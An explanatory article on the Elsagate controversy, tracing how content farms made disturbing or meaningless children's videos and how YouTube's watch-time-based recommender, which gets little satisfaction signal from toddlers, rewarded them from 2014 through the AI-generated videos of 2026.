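# How content farms exploited YouTube's recommendations to young children

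## What happened on children's YouTube

In 2017, internet users gave the name Elsagate to a controversy over YouTube videos that looked like children's entertainment but contained violence, sexual situations, frightening medical scenes or plain nonsense. The name combines Elsa, the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*, with "-gate", a suffix used for scandals since Watergate. Elsa appeared in many of the videos, often beside Spider-Man, and the makers used both characters without permission. Producers had been making such videos since about 2014. YouTube removed a great many of them at the end of 2017, but similar ones returned with new characters, and again after generative AI made animation almost free.

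### How YouTube picks videos and pays for them

YouTube's recommender is the system that chooses which videos to offer a viewer or play next. It fills the home page and the column of suggestions beside a video, and it can start another video when one ends if the viewer does nothing. It bases its choices on engagement, the record of what viewers click, what they like and how long they watch. Since 2012, watch time, the number of minutes viewers spend on a video, has been one of the main quantities YouTube's ranking predicts.

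Watch time is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, in this case whether the viewer benefited from the video. It works as long as videos that are watched for longer also tend to benefit viewers more. Optimization gaming means scoring well on the proxy without delivering what it stands for. A video maker can do this with a video that holds a two-year-old's attention but offers nothing else.

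The motive is advertising income. YouTube sells adverts that run with the videos and shares the proceeds with channels through its Partner Program. Google, which owns YouTube, earns from the same adverts, as the Boston public broadcaster GBH (2017) pointed out. More views therefore tend to mean more money for both the channel and Google, unless YouTube takes a video down or demonetizes it, which means leaving it online without the right to earn. A content farm makes many cheap videos, so no single one has to earn much.

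Small children watch the videos on the main YouTube site, often through a parent's account, or on YouTube Kids, a separate app that the company launched in February 2015. Business Insider's *YouTube is reportedly pointing kids to thousands of disturbing, violent, and inappropriate* says the app had more than 11 million viewers a week by the time of the 2017 scandal. YouTube says the app has stricter standards for which videos it includes. Parents can limit viewing time and turn off search.

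In 2017, screening for the YouTube Kids app was mostly automatic. Software checked videos before they appeared in the app, and human moderators reviewed those that users or other software had flagged. The app was closer to a filtered copy of YouTube than to a hand-picked library, and until 2018 parents could not restrict it to channels that people had reviewed. Coverage of Elsagate often does not distinguish between the app and the main YouTube site. The enormous view counts in the press are channel totals on YouTube, and they do not show how many of those views came through the app.

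### From Toy Monster to AI slop

One of the earliest channels was Toy Monster. Its makers say they were a group of friends in Canada who started it in 2014 with skits that used toys and action figures. In the summer of 2015 they noticed a handful of other channels where people in costume played superheroes, and they switched to making similar videos. Their next channel, Webs and Tiaras, opened in 2016. Adults dressed as Spider-Man, Elsa and the Joker silently acted out short plots to royalty-free music, in videos with titles such as "Frozen Elsa gets CHICKEN FEET!". From April 2016 the channel ranked among the five most-viewed in the world, with more than 100 million views a week, according to *YouTube’s Latest Bizarre Trend Has Adults Dressing Up In Spider-Man And Elsa* (2017), an article in Tubefilter, a trade publication for online video.

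Numbers like these quickly attracted imitators. One American father told Tubefilter that he saw the format's view counts, showed his wife and ordered costumes. Within three weeks the family's new channel was getting 20 million views in 48 hours. The Awl's *The Ballad Of Elsa And Spiderman* described how makers of YouTube prank videos had apparently moved into the genre too, with sexualized versions that used the same bright colours and costumes. YouTube then suggested these videos beside the originals. Vietnamese authorities fined a man for uploading similar videos.

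Other YouTubers suspected that bots, programs posing as viewers, had inflated the channels' view counts, because the channels hid their likes and dislikes and the comments were mostly gibberish. The makers of Toy Monster replied that most of their views came from YouTube's suggestions and few from subscribers, that small children watch the same video over and over, and that the gibberish came from children banging on keyboards. Tubefilter thought this largely settled the matter, which seems generous, because the explanation came from the people under suspicion. But nobody produced evidence of bots, and the explanation fits how toddlers use a tablet.

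General news outlets began covering the story in early 2017. In March, BBC News' *The disturbing YouTube videos that are tricking children* (2017) reported hundreds of videos that put familiar cartoon characters into unsuitable scenes. It opened with a three-year-old watching what she thought was a cartoon about Peppa Pig, the British piglet. In the video, a dentist with a huge syringe pulled out Peppa's teeth to the sound of crying. One such channel, "Toys and Funny Kids Surprise Eggs", had more than five billion views. YouTube told the BBC that its staff reviewed flagged videos around the clock and removed unsuitable ones from the app within hours. Over the summer, the hashtag Elsagate spread and Reddit users began collecting examples.

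The affair became a scandal in November. On 4 November, The New York Times reported that disturbing videos were getting past the filters of YouTube Kids. One mother, for example, had found her three-year-old son watching "PAW Patrol Babies Pretend to Die Suicide by Annabelle Hypnotized", a counterfeit of a popular cartoon about rescue dogs. Two days later, the writer and artist James Bridle (2017) argued in the essay *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* that the newspaper had mistaken a fault of the whole system for a lapse in moderation. Bridle wrote that someone or something was using YouTube "to systematically frighten, traumatise, and abuse children, automatically and at scale".

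Bridle's essay did more than any other text to establish the view of Elsagate as a product of algorithms. Its evidence consists of videos that Bridle found by searching and watching. They show that strange material ranked high for ordinary searches such as "finger family", a nursery rhyme, but not how often children saw the worst of it. Bridle did not think that most makers meant harm. Bridle argued that the platform's scale and logic would produce such results anyway, and that outsiders often could not tell whether a person or a program had made a given video.

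YouTube acted within weeks. On 22 November Johanna Wright (2017), a vice president of the company, conceded "a growing trend" of content that tried to pass as family-friendly but was not. *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* set out her five-part plan, which included enforcing existing rules faster and removing advertising from offending videos. The plan also included blocking inappropriate comments on videos that featured minors, according to CBS News' *YouTube outlines "approach to protect families" following criticism*. By the end of the month YouTube had taken down more than 150,000 videos.

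Reports continued in 2018. The affair is now listed as Incident 1 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems have caused harm or come close to it. The entry, titled *Google's YouTube Kids App Presents Inappropriate Content*, attributes the problem to both YouTube's filtering and its recommendation algorithms, and gathers 14 reports and documents.

The entry covers more than Elsagate, though. It dates the incident to 19 May 2015, before Webs and Tiaras existed, and its oldest item is a petition from parents who had found swearing, drinking and smoking in the app. One of the latest items is a 2018 report that children could watch David Icke's conspiracy videos there. The entry lists the nature of the problem as "Unknown/unclear", rather than as a mismatch with the designers' intentions, a change in the system's surroundings or inputs, or a failure of monitoring.

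After the purge, videos in the genre featured different characters. In March 2021, the magazine Wired found dozens of grotesque animations aimed at fans of the video games Minecraft and Among Us, on pages where YouTube grouped videos by topic. Wired noted that this was not a direct repeat of Elsagate. The videos were absent from YouTube Kids, and much of the shocking material appeared only in the thumbnails, the still images that advertise videos. In 2022, Newsweek reported on videos with characters from horror games that children like, such as Five Nights at Freddy's and Poppy Playtime. Some showed drugs, murder and school shootings. YouTube responded that the content had not been found in the Kids app, its recommended product for children under 13. Sonia Livingstone, a psychologist who studies children's safety online, thought this was insufficient because children could still reach the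 videos on the main site.

AI-generated children's videos began to spread from about 2023, as they became much cheaper to make. Some brought back the horror themes of earlier children's videos. A 2025 Wired investigation, summarized by Android Authority, described channels that showed Minions, Thomas the Tank Engine and many cats in scenes of bodily mutilation and transformation. More of the recent coverage is about what critics call AI slop, low-quality video mass-produced with generative AI. Fortune (2026) cites cartoon animals that endlessly repeat a task and "educational" videos with garbled information.

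In February 2026 The New York Times returned to the subject, examining more than 1,000 videos that YouTube had recommended to young children, mainly in Shorts, its feed of brief clips. The Star's reprint of the article, *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026), describes channels that claimed to teach toddlers the alphabet and the names of animals, and a version of "Old MacDonald" in which a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. Many of the accounts did not show who ran them. One producer who spoke to the reporters, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan, made AI videos for children full-time. She said she was following the model of children's television, which also relies on visual effects.

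At the start of April, more than 200 organizations and experts wrote to the heads of YouTube and Google. The children's advocacy group Fairplay organized the letter, and the American Federation of Teachers signed it, according to Tubefilter's *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (2026). Investigations by Canada's public broadcaster and the Spanish newspaper El País followed within weeks. In July, YouTube tightened the Partner Program's rules against low-effort content farming without banning AI, according to Pal's *New YouTube guidelines are looking to end AI slop and clickbait traps* (2026). In November, YouTube still did not block AI-generated videos, according to Oisin's *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (2026).

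### Three kinds of video under one name

People have used the word Elsagate for three kinds of video that share little besides their audience: disturbing cartoons and skits with borrowed characters, films of real children in distress, and mass-produced, meaningless videos that seem harmless. The following sections focus on the borrowed characters and the mass production because these are most relevant to what a recommender promotes.

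Videos of real children raise a different problem, since the child being filmed may be the victim. The best-known case was Toy Freaks, a channel with more than eight million subscribers on which a father filmed his two daughters. Bridle describes scenes of the girls vomiting and in pain, which many viewers considered abusive or close to it. YouTube closed the channel in November 2017. Child-protection officials in two American states investigated, and in December the authorities announced that the father would face no criminal charges. YouTube's clean-up in November also dealt with predatory comments under videos of children, so its totals are a poor guide to the number of disturbing cartoons.

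Any harm from videos with borrowed characters falls on the children who watch them, but the label "Elsagate" is too broad even for these videos. BBC News distinguished parodies so extreme that they were plainly for adults, unlicensed copies that raised at most a copyright concern, and lookalikes that were both disturbing and close enough to the original to fool a child. Only the lookalikes fit the popular idea of Elsagate. Many of the costume skits also fit it poorly. They were crude and odd, but Tubefilter found that most of the sexual or scatological ones drew tens of thousands of views, while the milder originals drew millions.

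Mass-produced videos appear to be the largest category by count. Bridle put the number of "Finger Family" videos on YouTube at 17 million or more, without explaining the figure. A typical video from 2017 has a title that begins "Wrong Heads Disney Wrong Ears Wrong Legs", followed by references to colours, the Finger Family and nursery rhymes. The heads of characters from Disney's *Aladdin* float onto the wrong bodies while the song plays, and a little girl from a different film cries at each mismatch and cheers at each match. Its channel had 170 subscribers, and Bridle thought there were thousands of similar channels.

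Most of the AI videos of 2026 are of this type. *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知* (张, 2026), a Chinese article on the Canadian and Spanish investigations, describes a ten-second clip in which a wolf cub hatches from an egg, followed by a tiger cub and a young goat. Nothing in it is violent or obscene, but some child-development specialists object to such clips because toddlers are still learning how the world works.

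A video can belong to more than one kind. In the Peppa Pig dentist video that Bridle watched, the torture scene is followed by a group of Iron Man robots performing the dance from the "Learn Colours" videos, another staple of the mass producers.

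## What the recommender measured, and why small children mislead it

Years before Elsagate, other YouTube users had worked out how to tailor videos to the recommender. In 2012 a user could still post a video as a formal response to someone else's, and the recommender gave responses so much weight that they rose almost automatically to the top of the suggestions beside the original. A few women, who became known as reply girls, took advantage of this by filming short, often irrelevant comments on popular videos, with titles that began with "Re:" and thumbnails that showed their cleavage. Press estimates put the earnings of the best known, Alejandra Gaitan, at around $100 for a typical video and close to $1,000 for a popular one. Many viewers disliked the videos, but this pushed them higher because the recommender treated a dislike like any other engagement.

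In March 2012 YouTube changed the recommender to favour videos that people kept watching. Gaitan feared that this would "kill almost every reply channel", which was what YouTube intended. By October YouTube had added watch time to its search ranking as well, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Time Watched Now A YouTube Search Ranking Factor* (2012).

YouTube later published a history of the recommender by an employee who had spent more than ten years building it. According to that history, the company had learned by 2011 that a click does not mean anyone really watched the video. For example, a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on one promising thumbnail after another, only to find people in their bedrooms talking about the match. Each of those videos would look like a success if YouTube counted clicks, but only the real highlights would if it counted minutes watched.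 When YouTube added watch time to the recommender, views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change.

Measuring watch time worked well against reply girls, who relied on clicks from people who soon left. It worked much less well with viewers who let almost anything play to the end, as small children often do.

### How YouTube picked the next video

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016), written by three Google employees, described the system as it stood when Webs and Tiaras was becoming one of the most-viewed channels in the world. Scoring each of several million videos carefully would have taken too long, so the system worked in two stages. Candidate generation narrowed the millions to a few hundred, and ranking then scored those and put them in order.

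Candidate generation predicted which video a viewer would watch next from what they had done so far. A neural network represented each video as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The system described the viewer by averaging the embeddings of recently watched videos (up to 50 in the reported experiments). It did the same with recent searches, and added facts such as location, device, age and gender. The network turned all this into another list of numbers, and the candidates were the videos whose own numbers matched it best.

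In training, the engineers counted a video that someone had finished as a correct answer. YouTube also had thumbs up, thumbs down and surveys, but it had orders of magnitude more viewing records. They also corrected a bias towards old videos, since a network that learns from several weeks of history tends to favour whatever was popular then. In live tests, the correction greatly increased the watch time of recent uploads.

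By 2019 YouTube was using several candidate generators at once. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong, Wei and colleagues, 2019) mentions one that matched the topic of the current video and another that picked videos often watched along with it.

With only a few hundred videos left, the ranking network could use far more information about each. It had hundreds of inputs, and the most useful described what the viewer had done with similar videos, such as how many they had watched from the same channel or how long ago they had last watched one on the same topic. A video's score dropped if YouTube had recently recommended it and the viewer hadn't watched it. The scores determined the order of the list, and with autoplay on, the next video could start without a click.

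### The 2016 ranking formula

The score was generally a simple function of how many minutes of viewing YouTube could expect each time it displayed a video's thumbnail, which engineers call an impression. Covington and colleagues constantly adjusted the exact function in response to live tests.

To estimate this they adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as whether somebody will click. Logistic regression learns odds, the number of cases with a yes divided by the number with a no. If YouTube shows a video N times and gets k clicks, the odds of a click are k/(N − k). The engineers' change was to weight each clicked impression by the time the viewer then spent watching. An impression without a click still counted once. The odds then become

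odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

where T₁ to Tₖ are the watch times after each click, here in minutes.

Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. Video A gets 100 clicks, and its viewers watch for 3 minutes. Video B gets 40 clicks, but its viewers watch for 30 minutes.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Total minutes watched | 300 | 1,200 |
| Ordinary odds of a click | 100/900 = 0.11 | 40/960 = 0.04 |
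| Odds weighted by minutes | 300/900 = 0.33 | 1,200/960 = 1.25 |
| Actual minutes per impression | 0.30 | 1.20 |

A ranks first by clicks, but B ranks first by weighted odds, which are almost four times A's even though fewer than half as many people clicked on B.

The method works because the weighted odds are close to the actual minutes per impression. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by N gives E[T]/(1 − P), where E[T] is the average watch time per impression and P is the share of impressions that lead to a click. When P is small, this is roughly E[T] × (1 + P), only slightly more than E[T]. The odds are 11% too high for Video A and 4% too high for Video B. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) gives the same derivation and puts the click rate at around 1%, so the usual error would also be about 1%.

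The engineers tested the weighting by training a version of the network that counted all impressions equally. Whenever the network scored an ignored video above one that the person went on to watch, they counted the watched video's watch time as mispredicted. The unweighted version did 4.1% worse on this measure.

The approximation fails when videos play without a click, as *SWaT* (2024) points out about short-video feeds. If a video starts in 900 of 1,000 impressions and runs for 3 minutes each time, the formula gives 2,700/100 = 27 minutes per impression, when the true figure is 2.7. It is unknown whether YouTube ever overrated children's videos in this way. Covington and colleagues do not mention autoplay or explain how the company recorded a video that nobody had clicked on.

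A more basic limitation is that the formula doesn't account for why a video kept playing. Thirty minutes of a concert and thirty minutes of Finger Family songs left playing after a child has wandered off add the same amount to the total. The engineers knew about the general problem and wrote that they "rarely obtain the ground truth of user satisfaction" and had to work with noisy signals instead.

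### From watch time to predicted satisfaction

By 2019 YouTube had replaced the 2016 formula, and the ranking network made several predictions about each candidate video at once. Zhao and colleagues sort these into engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals. The system multiplied the predictions into one score, using weights that the engineers set by hand. They made this change because no single behaviour reliably shows how much a user values a video. For example, a user may click on a video and end up not liking it.

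Zhao and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. The network learns from what people watched, but people can only watch what the recommender shows them. Someone may have clicked on a video because it was at the top of the list, and a network trained on that click will tend to put similar videos at the top again. They corrected for a video's position in the list, but called how to remove such biases in general "an open question".

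YouTube's measure of satisfaction relies heavily on surveys. The company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people never answer, so YouTube uses a model trained on the answers it has to predict how everyone else would have responded. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that the company was still working out what "quality" meant.

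Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, presented a newer ranking method, which YouTube introduced first for the suggestions beside a video and then on the home page and in Shorts. They model a viewer who goes down a list and, at each video, either clicks, gives up on the list or moves on to the next item. The score of a video is

[p(click) / (p(click) + p(give up))] × lift

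Here p(click) and p(give up) are the probabilities that a viewer who reaches the video clicks on it or gives up on the list. The lift is how much more satisfaction YouTube expects over the longer run if the viewer clicks than if they give up. Giving up does not count as zero, since the viewer may return later through the home page or a search.

When Wu and colleagues removed that comparison in a live experiment, the suggestions beside videos contributed 0.2% more to YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction, but the total for the whole platform fell by 0.46%. So a list of suggestions can get better at holding people while the service as a whole gets slightly worse for them by the company's own measure.

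The most recent account comes from an interview with Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, which YouTube published in September 2026. According to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, Beaupré said that no metric by itself is a good indicator of value, and that the weights differ between people and change over time for the same person. Time spent may matter more on a television, and a like or dislike may be more informative on a phone, where it is easier to give. He said YouTube does not want to "just assume that all time is valuable", because a viewer may sit through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. These are the company's claims about itself, made in response to a YouTube employee's questions, and PPC Land notes that the interview included no supporting data.

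As far as the published papers show, YouTube ranked the costume skits of 2016 mainly by watch time and ranks the AI videos of 2026 by some mixture of watch time and predicted satisfaction. It also changed its ranking of children's videos in 2019 and surveyed viewers again in 2026. For small children, though, the newer signals are less reliable than they seem.

### What a small child's viewing reveals

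An undated leaflet from YouTube groups its evidence about a video into appeal (whether people click), engagement (how long they watch) and satisfaction (likes, dislikes and surveys). YouTube's help page lists the main signals as watch history, search history, subscriptions, likes, dislikes, satisfaction surveys, and the "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" buttons. A three-year-old who cannot read or type produces little besides a watch history, so YouTube gets almost no evidence of the child's satisfaction.

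This is an inference from what children can do at that age, since YouTube has not published figures on who uses which signal. Small children do press buttons, but if toddlers really typed the gibberish comments under Toy Monster's videos, a toddler's "like" means little more than those comments do. A parent could reject bad videos for the child, if the parent sees them and knows how. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) tested the rejection buttons because so little was known about how well they work or whether users are aware of them.

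Predicted survey answers probably do not fill the gap. The model that predicts them learns from people who answer surveys, which two-year-olds cannot do, so its prediction for a nursery-rhyme video must come from the answers of adults and older children, or from the video's resemblance to others. A parent may give a video five stars because it kept a child quiet for twenty minutes. YouTube has not explained how the model handles videos for small children, so this too is an inference.

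That leaves watch time, which is informative mainly because viewers can stop. In an experiment reported in *Coco's Videos*, Hiniker, Heung, Hong and colleagues (2018) gave 24 families a video app to use for three weeks. Preschool children used the app to plan what they would watch. After the planned videos, one version let the child decide whether to stop, another enforced the plan, and a third kept playing more videos, as autoplay does. With the third version, children watched for longer and were less likely to stop by themselves, and parents had to step in more. The study was small and did not use YouTube, but it shows that part of a young child's watch time can come from the design of the player rather than the appeal of the next video.

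Repetition is harder to interpret. An adult who plays a video ten times probably likes it a lot, and perhaps a toddler does too. Crawley, Anderson and colleagues (1999) showed three- to five-year-olds an episode of *Blue's Clues*, an educational television programme, either once or five times. Those who saw it five times understood it better and joined in more. A child who wants the same video again may therefore be learning from it, but may also want it for its catchy tune or because its thumbnail is the only one they recognize. Watch time does not distinguish between these cases.

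Recommendations can also go wrong when a child uses a parent's account, because the recommender combines the child's viewing with the parent's age, gender and searches. In the 2016 experiments, the viewing history held up to 50 recent videos, all of which a child watching three-minute clips can replace in two and a half hours. YouTube says the home page relies primarily on watch history, so the parent may then find it full of nursery rhymes, while the child may get suggestions that partly reflect the parent's taste in horror films. How often this happens is unknown. Parents can pause or delete the history, but they may not think to do so.

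The 2016 system reduced the influence of small children in one way. Covington and colleagues trained the candidate generator on a fixed number of examples from every user, so that a small group of very active viewers would not dominate. An account on which a toddler watched all day therefore had no more influence at that stage than one used much less. Covington and colleagues mention no such limit for training the ranking network, where minutes watched counted directly.

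All of this concerns the main site. YouTube has not made public how the YouTube Kids app ranks videos, and none of the engineers' papers describes it. The app can recommend only from its smaller selection, but outsiders cannot tell how much weight its ranking gives to watch time.

### Why longer sessions can mean less benefit

Adults, too, watch more than they want to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who puts out a bowl of potato chips. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl away. A host who judges only by how many chips are gone will refill it in both cases. The argument applies even to a platform that only wants its users to be happy.

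Kleinberg and colleagues model the viewer as two selves, an impulsive one that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a thoughtful one whose preferences count as what the viewer really wants. Each video appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, which they call moreishness. If it does, the viewer goes straight on to the next video. Otherwise, the thoughtful self can decide whether to leave. After each video, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability q. As long as it does, a video is worth v on average. Throughout the session, the viewer also gives up W per video, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

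A session therefore has two parts. While the thoughtful self is still interested, the viewer gains v − W per video, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) videos on average. After that the viewer has had enough but stays until a video fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This part lasts for p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each costs the viewer W. Adding them up gives

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

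expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the viewer does not visit at all, and the session length is zero.

If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, with no moreishness, the viewer watches 5 videos on average and gains 5 units of benefit. Suppose the platform then changes its selection and the average session grows to 9 videos. The benefit rises to 9 if the new videos stay interesting for longer (q = 8/9), but falls to 1 if they are harder to stop watching (p = 0.8). Sessions are the same length in both cases, so the platform cannot tell from session length alone which change it has made.

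In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, if the more moreish videos are also worth more to the viewer, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before diverging. But the researchers prove that when only moreishness changes, sessions are longest exactly when the viewer gains nothing. In the example, this happens at p = 5/6, with sessions of 10 videos. Beyond that point, the viewer realizes that visits are not worth it and quits abruptly, which at least gives the platform a sign that something was wrong.

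This last safeguard is weaker with small children. In the model, the viewer also decides whether to visit and can estimate fairly well what a visit is worth. For a toddler, a parent makes that decision, sometimes while busy in another room. In the example, p = 0.9 gives sessions of 14 videos and a benefit of −4. An adult would have stayed away, but a child with the tablet keeps watching until someone takes it back, and the recommender receives a record of unusually high engagement. Applying the model to toddlers is an inference, and the numbers are illustrative. How far it holds depends on how closely parents monitor the screen.

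The model also takes the supply of videos as given, unlike models in which creators compete for viewers. Within those limits, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of other data can help a platform separate videos that people value from videos they merely keep watching. YouTube can ask adults which videos they value, but for a two-year-old it has to ask someone else.

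## How producers fitted videos to the recommender

Producers could profit from the recommender without knowing its ranking formula. YouTube shows a view count with every video, so they could see which children's videos were doing well and make more like them. In *How Much Do Parents Really Know About YouTube?*, Ackermann discusses this cycle with Mark Bergen, a journalist who has written a history of YouTube. Bergen's example is "Finger Family", which started as an animated nursery rhyme. The recommender promoted it, more people watched it, and other channels made their own versions, some with actors in costume. YouTube's staff called this kind of imitation a "replica".

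Surprise-egg videos grew out of unboxing videos. *Unboxing Childhood* (Garlen and Hembruff, 2021) traces these to the early 2000s, when people began filming themselves unpacking smartphones and other gadgets. By 2013 the format had reached small children through a woman known as DisneyCollector, who unwrapped chocolate eggs to show the toys inside. Her channel and one other toy channel had a combined 38.6 billion views by 2018.

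Once a theme was popular, producers combined it with others. One surprise-egg channel that Bridle describes had posted 4,426 videos. One of its titles begins "Surprise Play Doh Eggs Peppa Pig Stamper Cars Pocoyo Minecraft Smurfs", which names a modelling clay, a video game and four sets of cartoon characters. Reddit users found free mobile games for children that mixed popular themes in the same way, according to Boing Boing's *#Elsagate* (2017).

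Producers also posted many versions because they could not tell in advance which would catch on. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 video in 100 catches on and that each succeeds or fails independently. A producer who posts 100 videos then has a 63% chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and one who posts 300 has a 95% chance. Exact copies would tend to succeed or fail together, which gave producers a reason to keep changing the characters and themes.

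The approach is profitable as long as the average video earns more than it costs. A channel receives 55% of the advertising income from its videos, according to On the Media's *Joke, Threat, Obvious*, so a very cheap video can be worth making even if it will probably fail. Producers could then make more of whatever had worked, as the makers of Toy Monster did when they switched from toys to superheroes. Producers did not have to consider whether a video was good for children or even made sense.

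### Titles for viewers who cannot read

Many of the viewers were too young to read the long titles, and Bridle thought producers packed them with keywords to get videos into search results, the column of suggestions and the autoplay queue. The effect on search is the easiest to explain, because parents and older children type words such as "Peppa Pig" and YouTube looks for matching videos.

The effect of titles on suggestions is less certain. The Week's *Does ‘Elsagate’ prove YouTube is too big to control?* reported that the YouTube Kids app chose suggested videos by "shared keywords or similar audiences", but YouTube has not published how much weight it gave to the words in a title. Titles could still help indirectly, because a video that people find through search collects views, and those views give the recommender data on which other videos the same people watch.

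The title of the "Wrong Heads" video with the characters from *Aladdin* is made almost entirely of such keywords, which the table lists in order. The last column is an inference, since nobody outside YouTube knows which searches led to the video.

| Words in the title | What they refer to | What they could match |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong Heads | A guessing game with swapped heads | Other videos of the same game |
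| Disney | The studio that made *Aladdin* | Searches for Disney films and characters |
| Wrong Ears, Wrong Legs | Apparent variants of the game | Videos of those variants |
| Kids | The intended audience | Parents' searches for children's videos |
| Learn Colors | A popular type of video that names colours | Searches for something educational |
| Finger Family | The song that plays throughout | Searches for the song and its many versions |
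| 2017 | The year | Searches for something new |
| Nursery Rhymes | A very broad category | Parents' searches for songs |

The keywords shaped the videos as well as the titles. In the "Wrong Heads" video, producers added the Finger Family song to a game that has nothing to do with fingers or families. Bridle guessed that the game began with a harmless video that made children laugh, and that producers added the game to their lists of keywords once it rose in the rankings.

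Professional performers worked from similar lists of keywords. Bounce Patrol Kids, an Australian group with almost two million subscribers, posted about one video a week with real actors. Its videos included Finger Family songs about Halloween, Australian animals, farm animals, safari animals, superheroes and Batman. Bridle found it strange to watch people act out combinations of keywords, writing that "even if you’re a human, you have to end up impersonating the machine", but did not accuse the group of anything improper.

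Uploaders can also attach tags, keywords that viewers do not normally see. klicksafe's *Disturbing YouTube videos with famous child heroes*, a German guide for parents, mentions unsuitable videos tagged "learn colors" and "fidget spinner", a toy popular at the time. A producer could copy a real cartoon's tags so that software that sorted videos by their descriptions would classify a counterfeit as children's entertainment.

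### Characters, silence and length

Borrowed characters helped videos attract both searches and clicks. A child who cannot read a title can still recognize Elsa. Bergen told On the Media that people were searching YouTube for *Frozen*, Elsa and Spider-Man, and that creators rushed to supply videos of them. These creators had little official competition because Disney did not put its most valuable material on the site.

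They also brought the producers unearned trust. On television, a parent who sees Peppa Pig knows roughly who made the programme and how carefully. When Bridle searched YouTube for "Peppa Pig", almost the whole first page of results came from the official channel, but one video came from an unverified channel, Play Go Toys, and a parent could easily have missed the difference. If the same children watched both, a recommender that looks for videos with shared audiences would learn to suggest the copy beside the original.

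Some producers put an innocent thumbnail on an unsuitable video. Adults who feel cheated stop watching, which reduces the video's watch time, but a three-year-old may keep watching or may not know how to leave.

Wordless acting made the potential audience much larger. Webs and Tiaras used music and no dialogue, so a child in Brazil could follow a video filmed in Quebec without translation. Other producers adapted popular formats to local audiences instead. Bridle found Finger Family and "Learn Colours" videos based on Tamil epics and Malaysian cartoons.

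Producers of nursery rhymes and cartoons often joined many episodes into compilations of an hour or more, and advertised the length. This directly increased watch time. Suppose YouTube shows a three-minute song and an hour-long compilation 1,000 times each, and each gets 50 clicks. If every child who clicks finishes the song, its score under the 2016 formula is 150 minutes watched divided by 950 showings without a click, or 0.16. If the average child stops the compilation after 15 minutes, its score is 750/950, or 0.79. The compilation scores five times as high although children watch only a quarter of it. YouTube kept adjusting its exact formula, so the real advantage may have been smaller.

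Frequent posting may have helped too, because YouTube's engineers had corrected the recommender's bias towards old videos. Producers may also have benefited from posting near-identical videos on different channels. The 2016 system lowered a video's score after someone ignored a recent suggestion to watch it. A copy at a new address would have avoided this penalty, unless YouTube recognized it as a copy. Having several channels also gave a producer some protection if YouTube closed one. There is good evidence that the makers of Webs and Tiaras posted near-identical videos across channels, but none of the known producers has explained why they did so.

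### The people behind the channels

Those makers told Tubefilter they were friends with no larger company behind them. On 23 November 2017 the French-Canadian outlet Tabloïd traced Toy Monster to the south shore of Quebec City. Its operators refused to be interviewed, and an actor said a contract prevented him from commenting. Tabloïd found identical material on numerous channels that the same people apparently operated. By then the operation was clearly a business, though a group of friends could still have been running it.

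The largest operation on record is Vietnamese. The New York Times linked Super Zeus TV, a channel of counterfeit cartoons, to a website registered in Ho Chi Minh City. A man who worked for the website said that his partners made the videos with a team of about 100 people. He is the only source for that figure, and he then stopped answering requests for an interview. The owner of another Vietnamese channel, which showed costumed superheroes, blocked its subscribers in Vietnam in January 2017 after parents there complained, so he apparently did not depend on his home audience.

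Toy Freaks began in 2012 as one American father's channel. According to What's Trending, it "created the 'Bad Baby' trend", in which children pretend to be badly behaved babies who scream and spit out food. Many family channels copied the format. Bridle, who was less sure where the trend started, found versions from Asia and Russia, and the same crying in animations by BABYFUN TV, the small channel behind "Wrong Heads".

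The father, Greg Chism, later told the journalist Jon Ronson, for a 2026 book on modern masculinity, that YouTube had enrolled him in an online course, given him a personal adviser, and encouraged particular content and titles to increase engagement. Chism has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, and he also told Ronson that some of the videos were mistakes. If his account is right, YouTube itself taught at least one producer what its system rewarded, so producers did not have to learn everything from view counts.

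Animation channels could produce more with fewer people. Videogyan 3D Rhymes, with almost five million subscribers, posted several videos a week that reused stock animations and soundtracks with different keywords. A friend of Bridle's who worked in digital video thought that half a dozen people, perhaps a few more, could make such videos from existing character models and libraries of recorded movement, and could revise them endlessly. The friend said that children's videos were one of the few ways an independent studio could earn money from 3D animation, because the audience accepted lower quality. The length of a video also seemed to affect its income.

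Paolillo, Harper and colleagues at Indiana University analysed a sample of children's videos published between January 2016 and December 2018. They found many production methods and messages, but also "the heavy imprint of the algorithm-centered commercial incentives" of marketing to children and attracting advertising.

### How much was automatic?

The evidence does not show that software made the videos Bridle called automated. Bridle wrote that the title of the "Wrong Heads" video "alone confirms its automated provenance", and that Videogyan's production was "clearly automated". But a person can type a list of popular keywords as easily as a program can, and a small studio with ready-made characters can finish several videos a week. Bridle's own friend described how people would make such videos.

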